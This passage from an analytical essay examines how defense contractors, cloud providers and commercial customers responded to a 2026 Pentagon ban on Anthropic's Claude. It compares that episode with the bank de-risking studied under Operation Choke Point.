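Taft also told readers that companies wanting Pentagon work had to end their commercial dealings with Anthropic. A version updated on March 27, three days after the government disowned the ban in court, still made this claim. The Mondaq alert that made the same mistake has the same title as Taft's and is almost certainly a reprint.

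Some lawyers urged restraint. *Understanding the Potential Anthropic Ban*, an alert on the legal news site JD Supra, noted that officials had so far announced the ban only on social media. It told contractors to "avoid premature action", though it too recommended an inventory. Anthony Kuhn, a lawyer who spoke to Defense One, warned that Anthropic could sue both the government and contractors that cut ties.

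Such a lawsuit would add a cost of leaving to the exit condition. The large contractor in the earlier example stands to lose $100 million and drops Claude once p passes 0.6 percent. If leaving also carries a 10 percent chance of paying $5 million in damages, the expected damages are $0.5 million, and the firm stays until p reaches 1.1 percent, which is still very low. A firm that merely lets a subscription lapse breaks no contract, so for many users of Claude the legal risk of leaving would have been close to zero.

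### Lockheed Martin and the ten startups

On March 3, lawyers specializing in government contracts and technology predicted that contractors would remove Claude even though the ban might fail in court, according to Reuters' *Defense contractors, like Lockheed, seen removing Anthropic's AI after Trump ban* (2026). They saw this as a sign of how quickly firms adjust to the administration's preferences when competing for its money.

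Lockheed confirmed the prediction the same day. It told Reuters that it would follow "the president's and the Department of Defense's direction" (Haider 2026, *Lockheed Pledges To Ax Anthropic's Claude AI After Trump Ban*). The company expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single AI vendor. Toropin reported that it would look to other providers of language models. In the exit condition, Lockheed's R was very large and its b, by its own account, was small, so even a slight risk was enough to satisfy the condition.

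Hegseth signed the designation on the day Lockheed spoke, but the Pentagon did not announce it until March 5. Lockheed may have known more than the public did, since the Pentagon had contacted it the week before. On the public record, though, it was responding to two posts, and the president's contained no instructions to contractors. Lockheed didn't say whether it would remove Claude only from military work. Removing it from that work came a few days before the law required it. Removing it from unrelated commercial work would have gone beyond the law, but Lockheed sells mostly to governments, so there was probably little such work.

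The best-known withdrawals were by companies backed by J2 Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in defense startups. Its managing partner, Alexander Harstrick, told CNBC that ten of its companies had "backed off of their use of Claude for defense use cases" and were replacing it. McNamee's account of the CNBC report came after Reuters' Tuesday story and doesn't mention the Pentagon's Thursday announcement, so the news dates from about March 4. Harstrick explained that most of J2's companies had large defense contracts and were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements". The ten companies may have begun to withdraw before there was any requirement.

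These startups acted early, but as far as Harstrick's account shows, they gave up only the uses that the designation covered. They moved faster than the March 6 removal memo later required, since it gave contractors 180 days. But a startup that depends on one Pentagon contract gains little by waiting until the deadline, and it might have made the same change if Hegseth, as a customer, had told it that a designation was coming.

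The CNBC report also described defense technology companies that told their employees to stop using Claude. Such an instruction could extend beyond defense work to marketing copy and software for civilian buyers. McNamee's summary doesn't say whether the companies made exceptions. This hardly matters for a company that does only defense work.

| Who acted, and when | What they did | Compared with the law |
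|---|---|---|
| Boeing's defense division, February 25 | Reported no active contracts with Anthropic | Nothing to give up |
| Civilian agencies, from February 27 | Blocked or canceled Claude | Acted on the president's order, so not over-compliance |
| Lockheed Martin, March 3 | Said it would follow official direction and use other models | Early for defense work, beyond the law for any unrelated commercial work |
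| Ten J2 companies, by about March 4 | Began replacing Claude for defense uses | Early, but within what the designation soon covered |
| Other defense technology companies, by about March 4 | Told employees to stop using Claude | Unclear without knowing which work this included |

Lockheed and ten J2 companies were reported to be leaving Claude, but the share of contractors they represent is unknown. Neither the press reports nor the court papers give the number that were using Claude for Pentagon work in February. Eleven firms would be 22 percent of 50 contractors but about 1 percent of 1,000. The press reports are also a poor sample. Contractors that kept Claude had good reason not to tell journalists, because publicity would have made them easier to punish, and the reports also miss any that dropped it quietly. Harstrick counted the J2 companies that were leaving but gave no number for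 those that stayed.

The Northern District of California gives a broader but vaguer account. It treats as undisputed that, before the injunction of March 26, contractors with Claude built into their government work began assessing their reliance on Anthropic and "in many cases" looked to end it. The court relied largely on declarations that Anthropic submitted, and its account does not show that these contractors ended their reliance. Many may have only made an inventory, as their lawyers advised.

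### Code that Claude had already written

Even a contractor that wanted to stop using Claude immediately could struggle to do so. Four technology trade associations explained why in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed on April 22 in Anthropic's appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Their members use Claude to write code, test products for security and find vulnerabilities. Once Claude's code is part of a larger program, companies can't cleanly remove it, and often can't tell which lines Claude helped write.

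A contractor in this position has to determine whether Claude is involved in any way in its work on the contract. Canceling its subscription stops new code from Claude but leaves the old code in place. If the Pentagon then demands a written statement that the contractor has removed Anthropic's products, an honest manager may not know whether to sign it. Leaving therefore protects the contractor less than the exit condition assumes.

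Replacing Claude can also take far more work than Lockheed's statement suggests. The associations said that it would take some members at least six months, and that many had found no workable substitute for some tasks. But Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called it "simple" to swap one model for another. Both can be right, because installing a new model is quick, but prompts, tests and security checks built around the old one may need to be redone. The defense official who described Central Command's work to Defense One made a similar point about the hundreds of hours the military had put into its version of Claude.

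Most of these costs came from the formal designation, so they aren't evidence of over-compliance. But the associations said Pentagon officials were pressing contractors to start the work within days or weeks, although the removal memo allowed 180 days. A contractor that hurried for this reason gave up time the memo allowed, but did so at its customer's request.

The associations blamed the Hegseth Directive for a different problem. They asked whether the ban on commercial activity was still coming, and whether it would cover Claude's code in a product already on sale to civilian customers. They also asked whether a cloud company that hosts Claude among dozens of other models counted as a military "partner", and whether it then had to stop hosting Claude for customers with no government connection. Neither supply-chain statute covers either case. Yet in late April, almost a month after the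 injunction, contractors were still asking these questions and making decisions that the associations called irreversible. A company that rebuilt its civilian product because of this uncertainty was over-complying in the full sense.

The brief doesn't name any company that did so or say how many did. The associations were arguing for Anthropic and had an interest in making the harm to their members look large. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation anyway, Reuters reported on September 25 in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

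### The cloud providers that stayed

The cloud companies mattered more to Anthropic than Lockheed did, because Anthropic relies on providers such as Amazon Web Services to train its models and deliver them to customers. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, wrote on X that the Hegseth Directive was "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude", because Amazon and Google could no longer host it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest American cloud companies, all do business with the US military, so the ban as written applied to them.

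Microsoft, Google and Amazon all kept offering Claude. Microsoft announced this first, on Thursday, March 5, and Google followed on Friday, according to heise online's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft strengthen Anthropic's position*. Microsoft said that its lawyers had studied the designation and that it could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Pentagon, including through GitHub, its platform for programmers. Google kept Claude on Vertex AI and Amazon kept it on Bedrock, their services for businesses that build on AI models. Amazon also kept it on GovCloud, which serves government customers, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

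These statements came after the designation and relied on it. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying the company understood that "the Determination does not preclude us" from non-defense projects with Anthropic. Amodei had said on Thursday that the Pentagon's letter covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts. The formal document therefore gave the cloud companies a narrower rule that they could openly follow. They had apparently kept selling Claude in the six days before it, when the only text addressed to them forbade doing so, but they did not publicize this.

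Their position differed from a typical contractor's in three ways. They earn money from each customer that uses Claude on their platforms, so b is large. The Pentagon runs much of its own computing on their services and could not replace them quickly, which lowers s. A company that can block a model for one customer can also separate military from civilian use much more easily than a company with Claude's code throughout its products. Anthropic lost some defense customers that week, but it kept access to the computers on which it trains and runs its models.

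## Sworn statements and revenue figures on other customers

The Pentagon paid Anthropic $2 million in 2025, according to the contracting records in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026). By the end of February 2026, the company's revenue was running at $14 billion a year. The Pentagon could therefore do little financial damage by canceling its own orders. To threaten the whole business, it needed firms outside the military to leave too.

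When Anthropic sued on March 9, it presented evidence that some other customers were pulling back. Finance chief Krishna Rao, chief commercial officer Paul Smith and head of public sector Thiyagu Ramasamy gave sworn declarations. Anthropic wanted a preliminary injunction, which a court grants only to a plaintiff likely to suffer irreparable harm, so the executives had a reason to describe the damage as severe.

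### What customers did in the first ten days

Smith swore that more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted Anthropic, expressing "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about the repercussions of associating with it, according to a Reuters summary of the filings, published in The Standard. Contacting Anthropic did not commit these customers to leaving, and many may have stayed.

Other customers went further, with one pausing a $15 million contract and a financial technology company cutting its contract from $10 million to $5 million. Smith also described two deals, worth $80 million together, that stalled over the customers' rights to cancel. A partner that paid Anthropic several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Smith said the switch eliminated more than $100 million in sales that Anthropic had expected but not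 yet signed. Reuters put the total value of disrupted negotiations with financial institutions at roughly $180 million.

Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, also told the judge on March 10 that a financial services company had paused talks on a $50 million contract and that a pharmaceutical company had asked to shorten its contract by ten months, according to *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*, a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle.

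These sums are hard to reconcile. If the $50 million negotiation, the two deals worth $80 million and the $15 million contract were all separate parts of the $180 million, they would account for $145 million and leave $35 million unexplained. If the $50 million negotiation was one of the two stalled deals, the gap would be $85 million. Reuters lists the $15 million contract separately, so it may not belong in the total. The $180 million alone is the better estimate of delayed business in finance, because adding the individual deals would probably count some of them twice.

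| Customer | Reaction | Sum | Known link to government work |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 enterprise customers | Inquiry | None given | Probably mixed |
| Financial services company | Delay: paused negotiations | $50 million | None reported |
| Customer with a contract | Delay: paused the contract | $15 million | None reported |
| Customers in two stalled deals | New terms: cancellation rights | $80 million together | None reported |
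| Pharmaceutical company | New terms: asked for ten fewer months | None given | None reported |
| Financial technology company | Reduction | From $10 million to $5 million | None reported |
| Partner on an FDA project | Replaced Claude for that project | Over $100 million in expected sales | Civilian agency |

Judge Lin's March 26 order also said that some customers had terminated contracts, but it gave no names or numbers. In every case with a known dollar amount except the FDA project, the customer delayed, renegotiated or bought less. The contracts in the disrupted talks were worth $180 million, which was 1.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time, or less if the contracts ran for more than a year.

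Neither press account dates the individual events. Those described in the declarations had happened by March 9, and those Mongan described had happened by March 10. Some customers may have acted before Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4 and others after. The timing matters little for a financial technology company's own use of Claude, which neither designation covered.

Anthropic also chose the examples. An executive who invents a canceled deal in a sworn declaration risks prosecution, so the events very probably happened. But Smith had no duty to list the customers that renewed or bought more that week. In its August ruling, the Northern District of California listed the inquiries and the FDA switch among the undisputed facts. The fact that the government did not dispute them adds only a little to their credibility, because the government probably had no way to check Anthropic's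 sales records, and it built its defense on national security.

### Which reactions went beyond the law

The FDA project involves the largest sum of any case, but it is a poor example of over-compliance. The FDA belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, which responded to the president's order by announcing that it would disable Claude. A company working for the FDA therefore had good reason to expect that the agency would no longer accept the model. Dropping Claude for private clients too would have been over-compliance, but the court mentions only the FDA contract.

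The financial technology company is the clearest case. It told Anthropic that the "situation" with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit to spending more on Claude, and Mongan told the judge that the company had "explicitly tied" the cut to the dispute. No statute or valid order required the company to do anything.

The other financial firms and the pharmaceutical company are probably similar. The press accounts don't name them, and a large bank or drug maker may well sell something to the military. Even if they do, neither supply-chain statute would cover their unrelated use of Claude, so their reactions also went beyond what the law required. Their motives are less certain, because the accounts quote a reason only from the financial technology company. A pharmaceutical company might want a shorter contract anyway, because models improve every few months.

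### Fear of punishment and doubts about the supplier

The exit condition from the earlier section, p × s × R > b, does not explain these customers' behavior well. If a firm has no revenue from the state, R = 0, so the left side is zero however likely punishment seems. Under the condition, such a firm should keep Claude, yet the financial technology company halved its contract.

It may have worried more about Anthropic's future than its own. On February 28 Bloomberg Government quoted Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, who said that barring Anthropic from working with military contractors, including partners such as Amazon, would be "a death blow" to its business. A customer that builds its product on Claude loses money if the service stops, even if officials don't know the customer exists.

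Let q be the chance that the government's actions interrupt the service during the contract, and let D be the customer's loss if that happens, including prepaid fees and the cost of a hurried move to another model. The expected loss is q × D, or $400,000 if q is 10 percent and D is $4 million. The customer can reduce D without giving up Claude by committing to less, signing for a shorter period or obtaining a right to cancel. Anthropic's customers asked for all three. These terms give much less protection to a firm that fears officials will punish it for dealing with Anthropic, because a firm that commits to only $5 million is still Anthropic's customer.

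A customer that protects itself in this way is a borderline case under the definition of over-compliance, because it isn't trying to stay clear of a rule or please an official. But the target still loses business because of the threat, through the decisions of firms that the Pentagon has no means of punishing.

Fear of an interruption should also fade sooner. An interruption became much less likely in early March, when Microsoft, Google and Amazon confirmed that they would keep offering Claude. That did not reassure contractors afraid of losing Pentagon work. Some doubt remained for everyone, since the government would not rule out further steps. On March 10 Mongan asked for a commitment that the government would not retaliate, for instance by executive order, before the next hearing. James Harlow of the Justice Department replied, "I'm not prepared to offer any commitments on that issue."

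### The forecast of lost billions

Rao's forecast was much larger than the losses Smith described. He swore that the government's actions could reduce Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", "adjusting for how likely any given customer is to take a maximal reading". The estimate weighted each customer's revenue by the chance that the customer would interpret the ban in the broadest way. For example, a customer that spends $20 million a year and has a 30 percent chance of leaving adds $6 million to the total expected loss.

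The forecast loss depends heavily on how many firms would over-comply. Rao estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue from Pentagon work alone were at risk. If that means less than $1 billion, and the total forecast of "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, more than half of the loss came from other business. Some of that was work for civilian agencies, and most of the rest must have been private companies' use of Claude outside Pentagon work. Halving the probabilities that these companies would over-comply would halve the forecast loss from them, but Reuters' summary doesn't give the probabilities Rao used.

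The forecast of a 50 to 100 percent loss covers only revenue from defense contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon. Losing all of it would require nearly every contractor to take Hegseth's post literally and drop Claude for civilian work too.

Ramasamy's figures were also mostly projections. He expected Anthropic to immediately lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from "existing and expected" Pentagon contracts. Much of that sum was probably business that Anthropic had not yet won, even if the $2 million in direct payments excludes sales through partners such as Palantir. He also said that more than $500 million in expected public-sector revenue could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether". Public-sector business had grown fourfold between December and January, so a projection made in March could easily have been too high or too low.

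The forecasts also assumed that the government's measures would last. The Northern District of California said Anthropic feared losing billions if the full restrictions were "permitted to stand" and the company could no longer do any business with federal agencies and defense contractors. The injunction of March 26 left little more than the section 4713 designation in force, so even a record year for Anthropic would not disprove Rao's forecast of what the ban would have done if it had not been blocked.

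On the day of the injunction, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported an even larger estimate from unnamed insiders, who expected Anthropic to lose tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. They too assumed the company would stay blacklisted.

### Investors

Rao also warned that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. On February 28, Bloomberg Government reported that investors were divided. One investor said that some backers feared the refusal would make the company look hostile and anti-American. Others supported Anthropic whatever it decided, and some pointed out that the company earned very little revenue from the government. Several said that investors who disagreed with Amodei were keeping quiet because he firmly controlled the company and Anthropic was the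 most valuable holding in many of their portfolios.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes if Hegseth got his way. But Google and Microsoft were still investors on March 10, and Microsoft filed a brief asking the judge to temporarily block the government's measures. Shareholders have more reason to resist than ordinary customers, who can move to another model, because an investor who sells in the middle of a crisis accepts a low price and gives up any recovery.

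Anthropic also closed a $65 billion funding round a few days before it confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on June 1, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. The round valued the company at $965 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), up from $380 billion in February. Investors might have paid more without the dispute, but Anthropic did not run short of capital.

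### Revenue after March

Sales grew even faster than the valuation. AllMind gives a run rate of $47 billion in May, more than three times the February figure. Wheatley's *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the second quarter. That implies revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the posts. The run rate reached $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

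The number of large customers grew too. The Chinese business site TMTPost reported in *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) that 11,900 customers were paying more than $100,000 a year by the end of October. The about 100 customers that sent worried inquiries in March would be less than 1 percent of that number, though Anthropic had fewer large customers then.

The company still warned investors in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the president's order and the designation, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protections in their contracts. Smith had described much the same behavior in March.

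These passages are weak evidence of actual losses. They describe what may happen and give no figure for business already lost. Companies routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out, and a company selling shares has a strong legal incentive to disclose too many risks rather than too few.

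### The missing comparison

This growth shows that the threat did not cripple Anthropic in 2026. The threat may still have reduced sales, but nobody can observe what sales would have been without it.

Very fast growth can hide a large loss. TMTPost reports that Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone. If the threat had permanently cost the company $2 billion a year in sales, the loss would have set it back by about six days at that pace, and an outsider could not detect it from the revenue figures. Growth would also have made the loss easier to bear, because $2 billion was a seventh of the run rate in February but only 2.5 percent at the end of October.

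Substitution further complicates the estimate. If Anthropic had more demand than its computers could serve, it could give a departing bank's capacity to another customer. The bank's exit would then appear in a sworn declaration but barely affect total revenue. The dispute may even have attracted business. Bloomberg Government found considerable support for Anthropic in the technology industry, including from some chief executives who praised its stance. Some of them may have bought more Claude as a result.

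A second government action affected sales in 2026. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied. It restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. If the rule covered only foreign users, Anthropic itself went further than the law required, perhaps because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. A customer that switched labs that summer might have been reacting to the Pentagon, the export rule or the sudden loss of a model it relied on.

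Comparing Anthropic with a rival removes some of these problems, since demand for AI was rising for both. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April. If fear of the Pentagon had spread widely among ordinary businesses, Anthropic should have lost ground to OpenAI, which had agreed to supply the Pentagon. This is the best available evidence that most commercial customers stayed. But the number of customers does not show how much each one spends, and Ramp's clients may include few defense contractors. Anthropic could also have gained because its models were better, and might have gained more without the dispute.

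A better test would compare customers that have military contracts with those that don't. Suppose contractors' spending on Claude doubled between February and June while other companies' spending tripled. The threat might explain the gap, but contractors might also adopt software more slowly. Their spending on OpenAI's models would help distinguish these explanations. If it also doubled while other companies' tripled, the threat probably had little effect on contractors in particular. If it quadrupled, many contractors had probably switched. The test would still miss any fear that contractors and other customers shared equally, including the doubts about Anthropic's survival that seem to have influenced the financial technology company. The labs have the sales records to run this test, and a payments company like Ramp might have enough data to attempt it.

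## Operation Choke Point as a natural experiment

Operation Choke Point, which the US Justice Department started in 2013, allows the kind of comparison that is missing in Anthropic's case. The program pressured banks over merchants the department suspected of fraud, and some banks responded by closing the accounts of lawful businesses. Because the department pressured only some banks, economists could later compare them with the rest and find out what happened to the customers who were dropped.

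### Subpoenas and a list of merchants

A merchant that takes money from people's bank accounts needs a bank to move it. Many merchants use a payment processor, a company that collects payments for them and passes the money through its own bank. In November 2012, Justice Department lawyers proposed stopping fraudulent merchants at the point where their payments pass through banks. The department issued 60 subpoenas between February and August 2013, according to *The FDIC’s Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach* (2015), a report by the Office of Inspector General of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Twenty went to banks supervised by the FDIC, which insures deposits and oversees many state-chartered banks.

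The department relied on a 1989 statute that lets it seek penalties for fraud "affecting" an insured bank and issue subpoenas without a judge's approval. In an internal memo quoted in the House Oversight Committee's *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), officials conceded that the banks they were investigating "have not suffered any actual losses". But they argued that a bank that serves a fraudulent merchant runs various risks, and that these risks were enough to "affect" it. Under this theory, which the committee summed up as "reputational risk", a bank could face penalties over a customer that had caused it no losses.

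Banks could use a 2011 FDIC article to guess which customers might cause trouble. It listed thirty categories of "high-risk" merchants, with Ponzi schemes alongside coin dealers, gun sellers and payday lenders (which make small, very expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday). The list predated Choke Point and prohibited nothing, but once the subpoenas went out, a bank could easily read it as a guide to what investigators would look for.

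In January 2014 Bank of America told a small business that it was closing the account after a review "in light of current regulatory trends affecting your industry". Two months later Fifth Third Bank told a customer that it would no longer serve payday lenders, which is de-risking in the strict sense. A trade group for payday lenders collected these letters for Congress, so they show that banks blamed regulators but not how often they did so.

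### What officials wanted and what banks inferred

The Republican-led House committee, which had 853 pages of internal documents, concluded that the program's purpose was to "choke out" lawful companies the Obama administration disliked. In a September 2013 status report, officials called it "a significant accomplishment" that many banks had stopped processing payments for internet payday lenders. The committee treated this as proof of its case, but officials had also written that the banks acted after finding substantial questions about whether those lenders' business was legal.

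In the same report, the officials recognized that banks might also have dropped "legitimate lenders", but did not think this "should alter our investigative plans", because those lenders could persuade the banks themselves. The department knew that its subpoenas might be causing over-compliance and decided to tolerate it. It had also proposed settlements that would bar banks from dealing with entire categories of business, including payday lenders and credit repair companies. That contradicts its public assurance that it had no interest in discouraging lawful conduct.

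The FDIC's inspector general was less critical of the agency and considered its role in Operation Choke Point inconsequential. The auditors reviewed 23 banks and found no case in which the FDIC had pressed a bank to refuse a merchant on the list, except for payday lenders. They also rejected the charge in the House Oversight Committee's *FDIC Senior Officials Acted on Personal Animus against Legal Businesses* (2014), concluding that the five officials they examined had not pursued personal or political agendas. Yet some bank executives told the auditors they believed the FDIC discouraged business with the listed merchants.

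If the auditors are right, a bank that dropped a gun dealer probably did so without any official asking it to, and is a good example of anticipatory over-compliance. But the economist Charles Calomiris disagreed in an expert report for a payday lenders' lawsuit, writing that some banks' agreements with the FDIC, or the policies they adopted under its orders, prohibited processing payments for gun dealers. A review of 23 banks could have missed these agreements and policies, so some closures outside payday lending may have been less voluntary than the audit suggests.

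### Eleven targeted banks and nineteen others

*Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) used Operation Choke Point to test whether pressure on banks hurts the businesses they lend to. The *Journal of Financial Economics* has since published the study. The University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans—and failed* gives the published version's main figures as more than 5,600 affected firms and a drop of about 10 percent in the credit lines of the small and medium-sized ones. The November 2024 draft, which contains the detailed results, has nearly identical figures of 5,670 firms and 9.5 percent.

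The data are confidential Federal Reserve records of corporate loans above $1 million at banks with at least $50 billion in assets, from mid-2012 to mid-2016. The economists had to infer which banks the Justice Department had targeted, because the department's list is redacted. They relied mainly on Calomiris, who named banks and the dates on which they allegedly began dropping high-risk customers, and checked his account against other documents and with former regulators. They classified eleven banks as targeted, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, and the other nineteen as not targeted.

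The results from this method show what happens to customers after banks give in to a threat, but not what share of threatened banks give in. A bank that received a subpoena and kept all its customers might never appear in Calomiris's account, and the study would then count it as not targeted.

To find the affected firms, the economists searched the government's industry codes for terms taken from the FDIC list, such as "firearm", "tobacco" and "gambling". They left out categories that might be illegal, such as Ponzi schemes. They also removed financial firms, including payday lenders, as is usual in this kind of research. Some matches are very broad. The search for drug paraphernalia, for instance, returned the code for pharmacies and drugstores, so the sample probably includes many firms that no regulator had worried about.

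The design is a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose a targeted bank cuts its credit to small tobacco wholesalers in Ohio by 8 percent, while other banks raise theirs to similar wholesalers by 1.5 percent. The estimated effect of the targeting is the difference, a fall of 9.5 percent. In simplified form the regression is

log(credit) = β × ChokePoint + firm effect + bank effect + group effect + bank controls + error

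where ChokePoint is 0 for every bank until the date of its targeting and 1 afterwards. The firm and bank effects absorb permanent differences, such as one bank always lending more than another. The group effect absorbs whatever happens in a given quarter to firms of similar size in the same industry and state. What remains, β, is the change at targeted banks that the others did not share.

The comparison is fair only if the two groups of banks would have behaved alike without the targeting. Before it began, their lending to these industries had followed similar trends, and they did not differ significantly in size, capital or profitability. Among firms that borrowed from several banks at once, targeted banks cut credit to the same firm by about 7 percent relative to the other banks, so lower demand for loans can't explain the drop.

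### Where the dropped firms went

Targeted banks reduced their committed credit, the amount they had agreed to lend, by 4.6 percent on average. The whole reduction fell on firms with less than $250 million in assets. Larger firms kept their credit, whether or not they were profitable. This fits the exit condition from the earlier section, p × s × R > b, if a bank earns more from a large customer than from a small one. A bank that wants to look cautious can start by cutting credit to the customers that earn it the least.

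Firms that lost credit found it elsewhere. Xu, one of the four economists, told the University of Rochester that when one bank gives up business, "another bank steps in and takes advantage of that." For a firm that had borrowed only from targeted banks, the chance that a targeted bank would end the relationship in a given quarter rose by 4.5 percentage points, while the chance of starting a relationship with a bank outside the targeted group rose by 7.9 points. Relationships with these other banks also became less likely to end, perhaps because firms took more care to keep them.

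| Small and medium-sized firms, 2024 draft | At targeted banks | Across all banks in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Committed credit | 9.5 percent lower | No significant change |
| Interest rate spread | No significant change | No significant change |
| Loan maturity | 2.2 months shorter, from an average of 46 | Shorter |
| Collateral | 18 percentage points more likely | More likely |

Most firms therefore replaced the credit they had lost, but not on all the same terms. Sachdeva and colleagues describe the new loans as similar to the old ones, which is true of the interest rate but slightly overstates the similarity overall. A small company that has to pledge its warehouse to get the same loan can't pledge it again for another. Small firms with a lot of debt also had about 3 percent less credit in total, while large profitable firms increased their credit by more than a fifth, possibly as insurance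 against further closures.

Even so, the firms' debt, profits and investment, each measured against assets, did not change significantly. The debt figure is especially useful because it includes borrowing from small banks and other lenders missing from the Federal Reserve's loan data. Affected firms also did not disappear from the data faster than comparable firms, as they might have if many had failed.

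The estimate for small firms is fairly precise, so noisy data are unlikely to have hidden a large change in their total credit. It fell by 0.3 percent, and the standard error implies a 95 percent range from a fall of about 2.5 percent to a rise of about 1.9 percent. The broad industry codes are a bigger worry, because they may group the firms that banks had reason to avoid with many others. If only a third of the small firms were ones banks had reason to avoid, a 7 percent fall among them would be only a 2.3 percent fall overall, which is inside that range. But by the same reasoning, targeted banks would have cut credit to those firms by about 28 percent, so the firms would still have replaced most of what they lost.

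The loan data also miss the smallest businesses. The House committee described a Miami gun dealer whose local bank dropped his online business. A shop like that may never have had a loan above $1 million, and losing a checking account could hurt it more than losing a credit line.

### Payday lenders that closed and payday lenders that sued

Online payday lenders fared much worse. Baugh (2015), in *Payday borrowing and household outcomes*, used transactions from a service that shows households all their bank accounts in one place. He identified 39 online lenders and found that 26 of them stopped lending, most within two months from August 2013. They had lost bank accounts as well as credit, and an online lender needs an account to pay out loans and collect repayments electronically.

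The 13 lenders that survived included the three largest, and they tended to follow state rules such as California's $255 limit on a payday loan, while the ones that closed did not. Baugh describes the ones that closed as unlicensed lenders operating illegally. A bank had good legal reasons to avoid them even without a subpoena, so dropping them was not clearly over-compliance.

Baugh's results are also the best evidence that the program protected consumers. He compared 7,070 households that had borrowed from a lender that later closed with 6,283 that had borrowed only from lenders that stayed open. The first group's payday borrowing fell by $109 a month relative to the second. In states that ban payday lending, where borrowers had few other lenders, borrowing fell by $137 a month. The first group also bounced about 18 percent fewer checks and spent about 3 percent more, so losing access to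 the loans seems to have left them better off.

These benefits came from closing unlicensed lenders, and they don't justify closing a coin dealer's account. Baugh also had no official record of which lenders the program had affected. He inferred this from the dates they stopped lending, so he couldn't have distinguished the program from another action against the same lenders that summer.

Some payday lenders stayed in business and went to court. Advance America and its trade association sued the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and a third bank regulator in June 2014, and other lenders joined later. They asked for an injunction to stop the pressure on banks. The court refused on February 23, 2017, according to the law firm Orrick's *District Court Denies Injunction Against “Operation Choke Point” Activities* (2017).

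One lender had received termination notices from 21 banks since 2013, but this was not enough to win. According to JD Supra, a lender had to show either that it had lost so many accounts that it was "effectively" cut off from the banking system, or that the government had broadly shut it out of its trade. This lender had not told the court how many banks still served it, and Judge Kessler observed that its losses revealed "almost nothing" about how many banks remained willing to serve it. The lenders were still in business, and many had replaced lost banks before. She also found only scattered evidence that regulators had caused the account closures.

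Under this test, every new bank a lender finds weakens its case. The same judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia still let most of the claims continue that July, in *Advance America v. FDIC* (2017). The government had presented undisputed evidence that three of the lenders still had access to banks and remained quite profitable. These lenders argued that continued pressure would eventually cut them off, and the judge found the newer plaintiffs' version of this claim plausible, "though just barely". The Justice Department officially ended the program a month later, years before new US rules against politically motivated account closures.

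The lawsuit shows that even a business the regulators openly disliked could lose many banks and still find others. It is not a measure of the damage to the whole industry, however, because only surviving lenders were likely to sue.

### Why some could switch and others could not

A tobacco wholesaler that lost part of its credit at Wells Fargo could go to a bank that had received no threat and had no legal reason to refuse, but an unlicensed online lender probably had no such option. The Justice Department had not subpoenaed every bank, but it was investigating banks' dealings with customers whose loans broke state law, so almost every bank had reason to feel threatened if it accepted the lender. The lenders also had little time, since most of the closures came within two months and they needed a working account every day.

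A simple calculation shows how much depends on the counterparties that remain. Let t be the share of a target's business that comes from threatened counterparties, and c the fraction of that business they withdraw. To replace it, the others must increase theirs by

c × t / (1 − t)

If threatened banks supply 60 percent of an industry's credit and cut it by 10 percent, the other banks have to lend 15 percent more to make up the difference. That is manageable, and roughly the kind of pressure that Choke Point put on small firms. If the threatened banks withdraw completely, the others have to lend 2.5 times as much as before, or 20 times as much if the threatened banks had supplied 95 percent of the credit. As the threatened banks' share approaches 100 percent, replacing their lending becomes impossible.

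Xu attributes the program's failure to its partial coverage and compares it to turning off one of a row of faucets. The study supports the claim that customers can switch to banks that remain unthreatened. It could not test whether pressing all banks at once would have worked, because the Justice Department never did so. Sachdeva and colleagues say the result is unclear, since firms might have turned to foreign banks or nonbank lenders. But they cite work by Daniel Green and Boris Vallee, which found that when banks stopped lending to the coal industry, coal companies could not fully replace the credit and their operations suffered.

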